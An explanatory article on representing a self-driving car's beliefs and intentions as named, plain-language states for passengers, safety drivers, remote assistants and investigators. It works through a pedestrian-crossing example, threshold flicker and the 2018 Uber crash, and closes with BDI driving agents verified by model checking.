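# Encoding a self-driving car's beliefs and intentions as explainable states for human oversight

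## Beliefs, intentions and the people who oversee a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Engineers usually grade these cars from Level 0 (a person does all the driving) to Level 5 (the software drives everywhere, unaided), on a scale set by the standards body SAE International. At most levels, somebody still watches the car, rides in it, helps it remotely or has to account for its actions afterwards. The software works on large arrays of numbers that none of these people could read while the car is moving. One remedy is to have the car report a few named states in ordinary words. A belief is something the system currently treats as true, such as "pedestrian at the crossing". A desire, or goal, is a condition the system has to bring about or maintain. An intention is a goal or plan it has committed to and is now carrying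 out, such as stopping before the crossing. An explainable state is a named combination of beliefs and current intention, with a plain sentence attached.

### Where a readable state fits in the driving software

Most driving software splits the job into stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a road surface and a list of objects, while localisation works out where the car is. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake. The boundaries between stages vary. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025), a review of 135 papers, treats the anticipation of other road users as part of planning.

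A state can be read off at each boundary. Beliefs can be read from the object list, which a few lines of code can turn into predicates, statements with a small set of possible values such as PedestrianNearby = yes. Intentions can be read from the planner's output. Goals are harder to find because the destination comes from outside, and much of the rest (comfort, caution, progress) is often encoded in the planner as numerical weights without names that a passenger would recognise.

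Engineers can read an explainable state from the car's software without changing how the car drives. They can also make the planner decide using only the state's named values, but then anything the state's vocabulary leaves out can no longer influence the decision. Some cars instead use a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. These cars have no boundary between perception and planning where engineers could read or insert the state, so engineers must either train the network to produce a readable state or infer one from the car's behaviour.

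Tekkesinoglu and colleagues found that research concentrates on explaining perception and control, with little in-depth work on planning. This gap matters for explaining intentions because the planner selects what the car will do.

### The belief-desire-intention model

The common frame for such states is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which began in philosophy. In the 1980s Michael Bratman argued that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning, and that no combination of beliefs and desires can replace them. His argument depends on the fact that agents have limited time to reason. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions of the deliberation. Plans help by reducing what the agent still has to think about.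 Someone who has planned to attend a meeting at a certain hour no longer reconsiders her whole situation. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes she will attend when she plans the rest of the day.

Bratman and colleagues turned this into a design in which a filter rejects options that conflict with existing plans. An override lets some of them through when they signal a problem or an opportunity serious enough to justify reconsidering the plan. If the override is too sensitive, the plans no longer save any deliberation, and if it is not sensitive enough, the agent fails to react to things that matter. A car committed to a right turn should ignore a gap in the left lane, but a cyclist coming up on its inside should trigger the override.

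Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, gave the three components a software form. Beliefs represent the state of the environment and change after each act of sensing. They can be stored as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. Desires hold the objectives and their priorities, and intentions hold the currently chosen course of action. Rao and Georgeff deliberately avoid the word "knowledge" because a belief gives only the likely state of the world and rests on assumptions, such as sensor accuracy, that sometimes fail. False beliefs are therefore normal in such a system. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, point out that desires may conflict with one another, whereas intentions must be consistent. For example, a car can have the goals of arriving on time and letting every pedestrian cross, but it cannot intend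 both to hold its speed and to stop at the line.

A BDI agent, meaning a program that chooses its actions by updating these three components, runs in a loop. For a car near a crossing, one pass would go roughly like this:

1. It perceives: the sensors pick up a person standing at the kerb.
2. It revises its beliefs. "Pedestrian at the crossing" becomes true, and the program removes whatever contradicts it.
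3. It generates options that suit those beliefs, such as stopping, slowing down or carrying on.
4. It commits to one of them, which joins the intentions.
5. It acts, by carrying out the next step of the intention.
6. It reconsiders, dropping the intentions it has fulfilled and those it can no longer fulfil, and starts again.

In the practical version that Rao and Georgeff describe, the options come from a library of plans written in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition and a body of actions or subgoals. BDI agents are readable in large part because a person wrote each plan and could give it a name.

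Commitment is the least familiar part of the model and probably the most useful to an overseer. Rao and Georgeff present it as a compromise between classical decision theory, in which the agent takes too long because it chooses again whenever circumstances change, and an ordinary program, which recklessly runs to the end whatever happens. Each commitment comes with a condition for dropping it. A blindly committed agent rejects any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops commitments accordingly, and an open-minded agent does the same for changes in its desires too. Rao and Georgeff give the example of OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Its scheduling agent kept to a landing order until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not make its assigned time,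 so a shift in the wind alone did not make it reschedule.

Rao and Georgeff value commitment because it reduces computation and steadies the agent's reasoning. Commitment also makes the agent more predictable to onlookers. Someone who knows that the car intends to stop before the crossing can expect it to keep braking when the pedestrian hesitates, provided they also have some idea of what would end the intention. Many motion planners, however, compute a new trajectory several times a second and carry little over from the last one, so the label "stopping" describes only the latest output and may not apply a moment later. Such a planner can have beliefs and goals in the BDI sense, but it has no intention unless some mechanism commits it to its choice.

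### Why this vocabulary might suit people

Rao and Georgeff gave communication with humans as one reason for keeping beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data structures. There is a fuller argument in psychology. *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) describes the concepts people use to see behaviour as the work of a mind. An observer with these concepts who watches a man take out a wallet in front of a cashier sees someone paying, while a person without them would see one object moving against another. People consider an action intentional when the agent desired an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to perform the action, had the skill to do so, and was aware of fulfilling the intention while acting. They also distinguish desire from intention much as Bratman does. A person can desire anything, including what somebody else does, but can intend only their own actions,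 and only intention commits them to act.

The match with BDI software is close but incomplete. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues note in *Why Bad Coffee?* that Malle recognises a further kind of reason, the "valuing", which expresses a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. They had to add it to the standard model. People also explain behaviour by citing things other than the agent's reasons. Knobe and Malle separate an agent's reason from the causal history of that reason. If a mother punishes her son because he broke a window, the broken window is her reason. Her being a tyrant may explain why she acted on that reason, but it was not her reason. The same distinction applies to cars. A passenger expects an answer like "there was a pedestrian at the crossing", while an engineer may care only about the causal history, such as "the training data came from cautious drivers".

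The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports de Graaf and Malle's argument that people will extend this way of explaining to machines, because they give artificial agents human-like traits and so expect explanations in the same terms they use for each other. Albrecht, Quillien and Lucas (2024) have since tested whether people do this, using 14 driving scenarios.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) offers a philosophical defence of attributing beliefs and desires to things in order to predict what they will do. One can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, or from its design, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside it. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act on that. This works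 very well on people, fairly well on chess computers and a little on thermostats. One can even say that a lectern "wants" to stay where it is, but Dennett discounts that case because nobody learns anything new about the lectern. A car is a much better candidate. A pedestrian who wonders whether it will stop has no access to its code, so the only practical method is often to consider what it has noticed and what it is trying to do.

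The obvious objection to attributing beliefs and intentions to a car is that it has no mind. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), a preprint that recommends explaining AI systems by their intentions, accepts that such systems lack consciousness and subjective experience, and so have no beliefs, desires or intentions. It defends using these words because they help people understand and predict the systems. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, cites a related claim by Thellman and Ziemke that people tend to use mental-state terms for robots without reflecting on whether the states are real.

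A good defence of describing a self-driving car in terms of beliefs and intentions is that these words can denote variables with defined causal roles. A belief is a value that sensing updates and that the choice of options depends on. An intention is a value that deliberation sets and that persists, selecting the next action, until its drop condition holds. None of this requires the car to experience anything, and an engineer can check it in the code or by experiment. Usefulness alone is a weaker defence, because predicting a car successfully in mental terms does not show that any particular named state is at work in it. Dennett tells of an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always "wants" the best way to ground. The reasoning worked, although nothing inside lightning corresponds to the want.

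The reply fails when the variable lacks the role. If software computes "yielding to pedestrian" for the dashboard and no part of the planner depends on it, the car doesn't have the intention it displays. The reply also fails, less visibly, when the variable's name suggests more than the variable tracks. Dennett observes that a thermostat's mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank, so its states are hardly about heat. Similarly, PedestrianNearby may be only a distance threshold on whatever the detector labels a person. It might be yes for a shop mannequin and no for a child behind a pushchair, yet someone who reads "pedestrian" will assume the car understands much of what people ordinarily mean by the word. The word "intention" can also affect who gets blamed. Malle notes that people hold agents more responsible for what they do intentionally, and a sentence about what the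 car intended can draw attention away from the company that set the threshold.

### The overseers and what each needs

The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people who deal with a self-driving car into end-users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. For oversight, dividing them more finely by task is more useful. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

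| Overseer | What the person can do | What the state has to convey | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Ask, object, end the ride | Why the car did something unexpected | Usually no deadline |
| Driver of a partly automated car | Take over, often at the car's request | What the car cannot handle, and where the danger lies | Seconds |
| Safety driver (trained to watch the automation) | Take over at any moment | What the car has missed, and what it will do next | A second or two, sometimes less |
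| Remote assistant (outside the car) | Answer its question or propose a path | What the car is unsure of, and which options it has | Seconds to minutes, often while the car waits |
| Engineer | Change the software | Which component produced the state, and from what data | Hours to weeks |
| Investigator | Establish the cause of a crash | What the car believed and intended at a given instant | Weeks to months |

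The passenger's need for an explanation is the least urgent. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* gives the example of someone who wants to know why the car has taken an unfamiliar turn. The two drivers need explanations they can read quickly, because at 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, or 28 metres while the driver reads a two-second sentence. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues warn, however, that in complex traffic a bare request to take over may not convey how serious the situation is, so that the driver takes control without fully understanding it. They suggest that the need for explanation may be greatest at the intermediate levels of automation, where the driver still has to supervise but is less engaged in driving.

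A remote assistant faces no physical risk but, according to the same review, still bears legal responsibility and emotional stress. An investigator starts work only after the event. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union: an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. The car's record is then a main source of clues. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) list questions that should be answerable from a record of mental states, such as which states held at a specific time, what triggered them, and which desire an intention served. The questions concern agents in general, but an investigator could use them almost unchanged.

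The literature covers these people very unequally. Of the 135 papers that Tekkesinoglu and colleagues reviewed, 67 specified who their explanations were for. The audience was drivers in 32 papers, passengers in 8, both in 7, pedestrians in 16 and other vehicles in 4. None of the 67 were for remote assistants or investigators. The remaining papers were aimed mainly at technical users.

### Faithful explanations and justified trust

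An explanation is faithful when it identifies what actually caused a decision, and plausible when it sounds right to the person who hears it. An explanation can be both, but a method that produces one quality does not guarantee the other. Omeiza and colleagues describe a system by Kim and others in which one model predicts the car's acceleration and change of course, and a second, trained on driving videos with handcrafted explanations, generates text. This training rewards sentences like those a person would write about the scene, but those sentences may not identify what caused the car to steer as it did. Omeiza and colleagues raise the same worry about most driving datasets, which contain video of the road but no data on the car's internal state, so explanations built on them may not be very faithful to the car.

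To test directly whether the state PedestrianNearby caused the car to brake, a tester can change it from yes to no, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the car still brakes. If it does, either the state was not the cause or there was a second sufficient cause, such as a red light, which the tester also has to remove. An explanation can be faithful even if the belief it reports is false. If a car hits someone on a crossing, "It did not slow down because it believed the crossing was empty" can be a faithful explanation, and the investigator needs to know that the car held this false belief.

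Faithfulness matters because people use explanations to decide how far to rely on the car. Omeiza and colleagues follow Lee and See in defining trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is justified, or calibrated, when it matches what the system can do. People leave a capable system unused if they trust it too little, and rely on it beyond its limits if they trust it too much. A fluent but invented reason can raise trust just as a true one can, so a rise in trust is a poor measure of success. Sometimes an explanation should lower trust. For example, a safety driver who reads "no pedestrian detected" while looking at a pedestrian should immediately trust the car less and brake. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study by Ayoub and others in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust once the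 car clearly showed its limitations.

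## A worked encoding: a car approaching a pedestrian crossing

### From a traffic rule to a plan

A pedestrian crossing makes a good worked example because traffic rules already specify much of what a car should notice and do there. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) propose a machine-readable version of such rules and try their method on two from the UK Highway Code. They condense one of these, rule 170 on road junctions, to three instructions: watch out for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross the road the car is turning into, and do not enter until there is a safe gap.

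They begin with a flow diagram in which the car is away from the junction, then at it, then on it. They turn this into a timed automaton, which adds clocks and puts a formal condition, or guard, on the moves between locations. Before the car E may look for a gap, this guard has to hold:

¬∃c : pc(c) ∧ ¬pa(E)

It means that there is no road user c with whom the car might collide, and no pedestrian ahead. The clock makes the check take some time, as it would in a real car. If a condition fails while the car is looking for a gap, it goes back and repeats the checks. Finally, Alves and Schwammberger sketch how the guard would become a plan for a BDI agent:

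`~potential-collision : ~pedestrian-ahead <- checkForSafeGap`

The tilde means "not". The trigger is the absence of a potential collision, the precondition is that no pedestrian is ahead, and the action is to check for a safe gap.

This plan covers only setting off. It does not apply while somebody is crossing, so it gives the car no intention then, and a display built on it would be blank when a passenger wonders why the car is standing still. To report "waiting for a pedestrian", the car needs another plan for the opposite condition, which is to stop before the line if there is a pedestrian. Alves and Schwammberger call their work a research preview and leave the implementation for later.

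"No pedestrian ahead" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the car has checked the whole crossing and found it empty, or only that its sensors have reported nobody. If a parked van hides half the crossing, only the second is true. Autoware's *Crosswalk*, which documents the crossing module of an open-source driving system, describes an option that makes the car stop level with the parked vehicle before going on, even if it has detected no one.

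### From sensor values to a named state

The following encoding is an illustration with invented thresholds. A car doing 10 m/s (36 km/h) approaches a crossing without traffic lights. Its goals are to reach its destination and to let pedestrians cross. The software supplies the car's speed v, the distance d to the stop line, a probability that somebody is on the crossing or about to step onto it, and a class probability for each object nearby. Three predicates turn these numbers into yes/no beliefs:

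- PedestrianAtCrossing is yes when the pedestrian probability reaches 0.7.
- GentleStopPossible is yes when stopping at the line needs a deceleration of at most 2.5 m/s².
- SceneRecognised is yes when every object near the crossing fits some known class with a probability of at least 0.5.

Under constant braking, the required deceleration is v²/(2d). At 10 m/s, stopping in 30 m needs 100/60 = 1.67 m/s², and stopping in 15 m needs 3.33 m/s². The car is therefore in a "stopping" state at 30 m and a "braking hard" state at 15 m, with the border at 20 m. The state depends on speed as well as distance, since at 15 m/s even the 30 m stop needs 3.75 m/s².

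The formula ignores the delay before the brakes act. With a half-second delay, the car travels 5 m before it starts to brake, which raises the two figures to 2 and 5 m/s². The formula is also misleading at the very end of a stop. A car rolling at 1 m/s with 15 cm to go also needs 3.33 m/s², so it would report hard braking as it crept up to the line unless the designer held the predicate fixed at low speed.

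The planner has four possible intentions: continue, slow down, stop before the line, and stay stopped. It adopts the intention to stop when PedestrianAtCrossing becomes yes, because its goal is to let pedestrians cross. Once the car reaches the line, it stays stopped until PedestrianAtCrossing becomes no. A small program, the encoder, reads the beliefs and the intention, goes down the table below and reports the first row that matches.

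| State | Beliefs | Intention | Sentence | What an overseer could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, not stopping | PedestrianAtCrossing = yes | Continue or slow down | "Not stopping, although there is a pedestrian at the crossing." | Safety driver: brake at once |
| Braking hard | PedestrianAtCrossing = yes, GentleStopPossible = no | Stop before the line | "Braking hard for a pedestrian at the crossing." | Safety driver: be ready to brake harder. Engineer: find out why the car reacted late |
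| Situation not recognised | SceneRecognised = no | Any | "Unidentified object near the crossing." | Safety driver: take over if in doubt. Remote assistant: identify the object on camera |
| Stopping for pedestrian | PedestrianAtCrossing = yes, GentleStopPossible = yes | Stop before the line | "Stopping for a pedestrian at the crossing." | Safety driver: check that the speed is falling |
| Waiting for pedestrian | PedestrianAtCrossing = yes | Stay stopped | "Waiting for a pedestrian at the crossing." | Remote assistant: if the person is only standing there, confirm that the car may go |
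| Crossing clear | PedestrianAtCrossing = no | Continue | "Driving on: no pedestrian detected at the crossing." | Safety driver: brake if there is a pedestrian |

Most of the sentences give both an action and a reason. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) cites a study of semi-autonomous driving in which drivers preferred hearing the reason ("obstacle ahead") to the action ("the car is braking"), but drove most safely when they heard both.

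The first row can occur because Autoware has a setting that cancels a stop when the braking it needs exceeds a limit, or because the planner has a fault. In either case, an encoder that used only the beliefs would display "Stopping for a pedestrian" while the car drove on. Autoware also moves its stopping point closer to the crossing, up to a limit, when the preferred point would need uncomfortable braking. The car can then report an ordinary stop but end up nearer to the pedestrian than intended, so the record should include the stopping point as well as the state.

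PedestrianAtCrossing is the hardest of the three beliefs to define because "about to step onto it" could refer to what a person has decided or to where she will be. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) separates the two, treating an intention to cross as an internal decision and a crossing prediction as a forecast that the person will be on the road. The two differ when someone means to cross but lets the car go first. According to *VLM-VPI* (2026), a paper on reading pedestrians' intentions from images, people frequently start or abandon a crossing with no warning in their motion, and cars often brake too early for someone who is giving way.

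Autoware's main test compares arrival times and does not include the pedestrian's decision. With the settings plotted in its documentation, the car does not stop if it would reach the possible collision point more than 4 seconds before the pedestrian or more than 13 seconds after. A car 30 m away at 10 m/s arrives in 3 seconds, so it stops for anyone due there within 7 seconds. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, that includes someone almost 10 m away. Few people would describe that person as "at the crossing", though stopping may be sensible.

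A predicate is more useful if a tester can check what its name implies. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) breaks rule 170 into yes/no questions for use in simulation, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road immediately in front of the vehicle. A simulation contains the true answer at every instant, so a tester could compare that answer with the car's belief and count the disagreements.

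### Thresholds and flicker

Suppose five successive readings, a tenth of a second apart, put the pedestrian probability at 0.72, 0.66, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.74. With a single threshold of 0.7, the belief goes yes, no, yes, no, yes, changing four times in less than half a second although the person may not have moved. Nobody could read a display that changed this quickly, and if the planner uses the same belief, it will adopt and drop the intention to stop just as often.

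The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to enter a state and a lower one to leave it. If the belief becomes yes at 0.7 and returns to no only below 0.5, these five readings produce no change after the first. However, the car can then hold a belief after the evidence for it has weakened. If the person walks away and the probability settles at 0.55, the car keeps waiting, even though that probability would not be high enough to make it stop in the first place. A reading of 0.6 can also occur with either belief, depending on whether the probability rose or fell to reach it. An investigator who has only the reading cannot work out what the car believed, so the log must record the belief itself and the time it began.

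A time buffer is another remedy: the software changes a belief only after the new evidence has lasted for a set period. Autoware uses one for hidden areas of a crossing, adding or removing a slowdown only after it has continuously detected, or failed to detect, the obstruction for a set time. A buffer can be dangerous when applied to PedestrianAtCrossing. In this example, a rule that required two consecutive readings of at least 0.7 would never register the pedestrian. Even with a steady signal, a car moving at 10 m/s travels 3 m during a 0.3-second buffer, which leaves 12 m to stop instead of 15 m and raises the deceleration from 3.33 to 4.17 m/s². It would be safer for the software to adopt the belief quickly and drop it slowly, although the car would then make more needless stops.

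Flicker in the beliefs themselves can have severe consequences. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her a vehicle, then kept changing the label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each change, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary. At other moments it expected her to travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

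Hysteresis on the label might not have helped, since it could have fixed the label at "vehicle". Keeping the record of where she had been would have been more useful, and Uber later changed the software to do so when the label changes. The car also had a one-second time buffer. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking while it checked the hazard, because Uber was worried about false alarms. At about 43 mph, the car covers some 19 metres in that time. It did not alert the operator when the delay began, although an early message such as "possible collision, checking" would have been the most useful state to report.

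### Which state wins when several apply

The table lists first the states that might require someone to act soonest. "Braking hard" comes above "situation not recognised" because otherwise an unidentified bag on the pavement would hide an emergency stop. "Situation not recognised" comes above "stopping for pedestrian" so that a familiar pedestrian doesn't hide the unknown object beside her. An investigator doesn't have to act that quickly, so the log should keep every row that fits.

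Showing only the winning reason can lead people to the wrong prediction. Autoware's tutorial *Driving through a crosswalk* describes a simulated car that stops at a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing. The display lists both as reasons for stopping, but after a short time it may show only the traffic light, even though the pedestrian is still in the simulation. Someone reading the display would then expect the car to go as soon as the light changed.

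Real systems can have many more candidates than six. Autoware's *Planning factors* lists twenty named reasons for slowing or stopping, each with a one-line description, for display to operators and passengers. Under the specification, the nearest should come first. Distance is a reasonable stand-in for urgency, although it would rank a red light 10 m away above a child running out 15 m away. The default software instead lists the reasons in a fixed order of modules, so an overseer should not assume that the top one matters most.

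The traffic rules also have an order of priority, which need not match the order on the display. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, wrote 313 machine-readable rules based on the UK Highway Code. A car sends their program its beliefs, its intentions and whether the situation is an emergency, and receives a list of actions that it "must" or "should" take. They found an implicit hierarchy in the Highway Code, in which a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. They did not model this hierarchy explicitly, and their program leaves any conflict for the car to settle. If an officer waves the car past a waiting pedestrian, the table's first row fits and raises an alarm with a sentence that is true but omits the officer, who is the reason the car kept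 going.

### How finely to divide the states

Three yes/no beliefs and four intentions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations, and the table has six names for them. Some combinations can hardly occur, such as a stationary car for which a gentle stop is impossible. Six of the 32 fit no row, because the car slows, stops or stays stopped although it believes that the crossing is empty and recognises everything near it. The cause may be a queue ahead or a fault in the planner. The encoder needs a fallback such as "Slowing or stopped, reason not available", because leaving the previous sentence on the screen would give a false reason. Autoware has a similar gap. Its module for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead labels its behaviour "unknown", and the default software leaves it out of the list, so the car can slow down behind another vehicle without reporting that reason.

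One more yes/no belief would double the number of combinations to 64, and giving PedestrianAtCrossing a third value, "possible", for probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7 would raise it from 32 to 48. The third value is still probably the best way to show uncertainty to someone with only a second or two to read, particularly if the car slows down whenever it applies. The raw figure, "72% pedestrian", changes with every reading, and few detectors are calibrated well enough that 72% of such cases are pedestrians. The log should include the number because engineers and investigators can use it.

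Dividing too coarsely also causes problems, because different causes get the same name. Autoware's default software names a reason after the module that produced it. The crossing module may stop the car for a pedestrian, for a parked vehicle that blocks the view, or for traffic that leaves no room beyond the crossing. If all of these are reported under the module's name, the description is "There are obstacles on the crosswalk" even when the crossing is empty. A passenger might reasonably conclude that the car has detected something that isn't there. The passenger would sometimes be right, as Autoware warns that its perception can mistake a tree or pole for a pedestrian. An engineer has to tell these cases apart, but the default software leaves the field for further detail empty.

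PedestrianAtCrossing also covers two cases that the law treats differently. In Britain a driver must give way to someone already on a zebra crossing, and should give way to someone waiting to use it. Collenette and colleagues simulated a car that obeyed only the "must" rules, and it turned right in front of oncoming traffic. A car like that might stop for a person on the crossing but drive past one at the kerb, and its record would look inconsistent because it would show the same belief both times. Collenette and colleagues point out that testers who can see what a car believed can judge whether it broke a rule because of a false belief or ignored the rule deliberately. Testers can do this only if the car's beliefs distinguish every case that the rules distinguish.

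More specific names also expose more mistakes. In *A Transparency Paradox*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people through three simulated drives of about four minutes each. On one drive the explanations were vague, with "road user" for a pedestrian and "traffic sign" for a traffic light of any colour. The other two drives had specific explanations, of which 1 in 22 was wrong on one drive and 12 in 24 on the other. The mistakes never affected how the car drove. Average anxiety on a seven-point scale was 2.81 with vague explanations, 2.79 with specific and mostly correct ones, and 3.93 when half were wrong. Specific wording did not itself make people anxious, but frequent errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist, did. The vague drive had no set error rate, so the experiment cannot show how much vague wording would calm passengers in a car that perceives badly. Calming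 them may not be desirable anyway, and a wrong label gives a safety driver useful evidence about the car's perception.

Different people need different levels of detail, so it makes sense to keep a detailed record and display a simpler version. Schwammberger and Klös propose a way to do this. They start from a timed automaton for crossing an intersection and link each action to the conditions that lead to it. They then remove the branches that a given audience does not need and attach plain phrases to the rest. The passenger's version omits the car's internal counters and its messages to other cars, but keeps the reasons for starting or aborting the manoeuvre. In the automaton, one reason for aborting is that another car's priority exceeds this car's by a constant s. For the passenger, this becomes "an emergency vehicle has right of way". Schwammberger and Klös have not implemented the method.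 They suggest that a human expert could supply the plain phrases, or that software might extract them from sources such as requirements documents.

### When the car does not recognise the situation

Every detector will eventually meet an object that fits none of its classes, so the designer has to decide what the car then believes. The Uber vehicle's software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It assumed the object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Failing to recognise something therefore made the car less cautious. The illustrative encoding should make the car more cautious instead. When SceneRecognised becomes no, the planner should slow the car, then stop it if the object is still unidentified when the gentle stopping distance runs out. Autoware has a setting for whether to stop for unknown objects at a crossing, which leaves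 the choice to whoever configures the car.

This state requires more of an overseer than the other five, because the overseer has to supply what the car lacks. "Situation not recognised" alone gives a remote assistant no information to act on. If the car instead reports "Unidentified object near the crossing", with a camera image and the option to wait or proceed, a person can answer in a few seconds. The planner also has to be able to receive that answer. Autoware's crossing module has a setting that makes it wait for approval, and a map can require approval at particular crossings.

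SceneRecognised depends on the detector giving doubtful objects low confidence scores, but detectors often give high scores to objects they have misclassified. A shop mannequin that scores 0.95 as a pedestrian counts as recognised. So does a scene in which the sensors have missed a person, because there is no doubtful object to lower the score. The state can report only the gaps that the software detects, so a safety driver should not take its absence as a sign that the car has interpreted the scene correctly. Raising the class threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would catch more doubtful objects, but it would also trigger the state for ordinary pushchairs and umbrellas, and a safety driver who sees the message at every crossing will soon stop reading it.

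## Driving agents programmed in beliefs and plans

The encoder in the crossing example reads a state from a planner that somebody else wrote. A car whose high-level decisions come from a BDI program does not need an encoder, because the program chooses each manoeuvre based on its named beliefs and goals. If the belief `safe_right` is missing, the car does not pull out, and an engineer can identify the line of code that kept it in its lane.

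### From distances to shared beliefs

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) programmed a simulated motorway car in Gwendolen, a language for BDI agents, using an architecture they had first built for satellites. An ordinary control system continuously handles steering and speed, and a BDI agent, the reasoning engine, makes the decisions. An abstraction engine between them turns measurements into statements the agent can reason with and turns the agent's decisions back into commands. On a satellite, for example, when the pressure in a thruster's fuel line drops too low, the agent receives the belief that the thruster is broken, not the pressure reading.

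In the car, the abstraction engine receives the lane number, the distances to the cars in front and whether a lane change is under way. It uses these to maintain a set of shared beliefs, which the agent can also read and change. The lane-changing agent uses seven beliefs: `in_leftmost_lane`, `in_rightmost_lane`, `changed_lane`, `safe_left`, `safe_right`, `car_ahead_in_lane` and `car_ahead_in_left_lane`. For example, `car_ahead_in_lane` becomes true when the car in front is less than 200 yards away and false when it is further away. This rule has no hysteresis, so the belief could switch rapidly between true and false when the distance is close to 200 yards.

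A simpler version of the car stays in one lane and relies on a belief called `safe`. The simulated environment calculates it with a formula that Loos and colleagues had already proved would prevent collisions. Roughly, the rear car must be able to stop before hitting the front car, even if the rear car brakes at its minimum rate and the front car at its maximum. If both are travelling at 30 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², they need 90 m and 56 m to stop. The gap must therefore be more than 34 m, plus an allowance for reaction time. The agent learns only whether `safe` holds.

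### How a plan fires

The car follows the British rule of keeping left and overtaking on the right. When `car_ahead_in_lane` becomes true, the agent switches from the "moving left" context to "overtaking" and adopts the goal `overtaken`. It pursues this goal with the plan below. In Gwendolen, a plan's guard is its precondition.

| Code | Part | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `+!overtaken [achieve]` | Trigger | The agent has the goal of having overtaken |
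| `B safe_right` | Guard | It believes that moving right is safe |
| `B car_ahead_in_lane` | Guard | It believes there is a car ahead to overtake |
| `B overtaking` | Guard | It is in the overtaking context |
| `~B in_rightmost_lane` | Guard | It does not believe it is already in the rightmost lane |
| `+.lock` | Body | Let no other intention interrupt |
| `-Σ(changed_lane)` | Body | Delete any old shared belief that the car has changed lane |
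| `perf(change_right)` | Body | Ask the abstraction engine for a lane change |
| `-.lock` | Body | Allow other intentions again |
| `*changed_lane` | Body | Wait until the lane change is complete |
| `+overtaken` | Body | Add the belief that the car has overtaken, which achieves the goal |

If the agent does not believe that moving right is safe, it runs another plan, which contains only `*safe_right`, an instruction to wait for that belief. A display could then read "Waiting for a safe moment to overtake". This explanation would be faithful because the plan that produces the message also keeps the car in its lane.

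The belief in the last line of the table, `overtaken`, has a misleading name. The agent adds it as soon as it has changed lane, when the other car may still be well ahead, so a passenger could read "overtaken" on a screen before their car has passed the other one.

### What the model checker proved

A program of this kind has a limited number of plans and yes/no beliefs, so a computer can work through everything it might do. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent's actual code. Wherever events could go more than one way, AJPF returns to that point and tries the alternatives. They let the agent receive any combination of shared beliefs whenever it senses, rather than modelling traffic. The single-lane car has four shared beliefs (`safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`), which makes 16 combinations each time. Some are odd, such as a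 driver who brakes and accelerates at once, but Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report that.

They proved the following property of the single-lane car:

□(A<sub>car</sub> accelerate → B<sub>car</sub> safe)

The box means "at every moment", A marks an action the agent has just taken, and B marks a belief. So in every possible run, the agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. This also holds when the human driver presses the accelerator, because the plan for that case also has `safe` in its guard. They proved that the lane-changing car moves right only if it believes doing so is safe, and likewise for the left.

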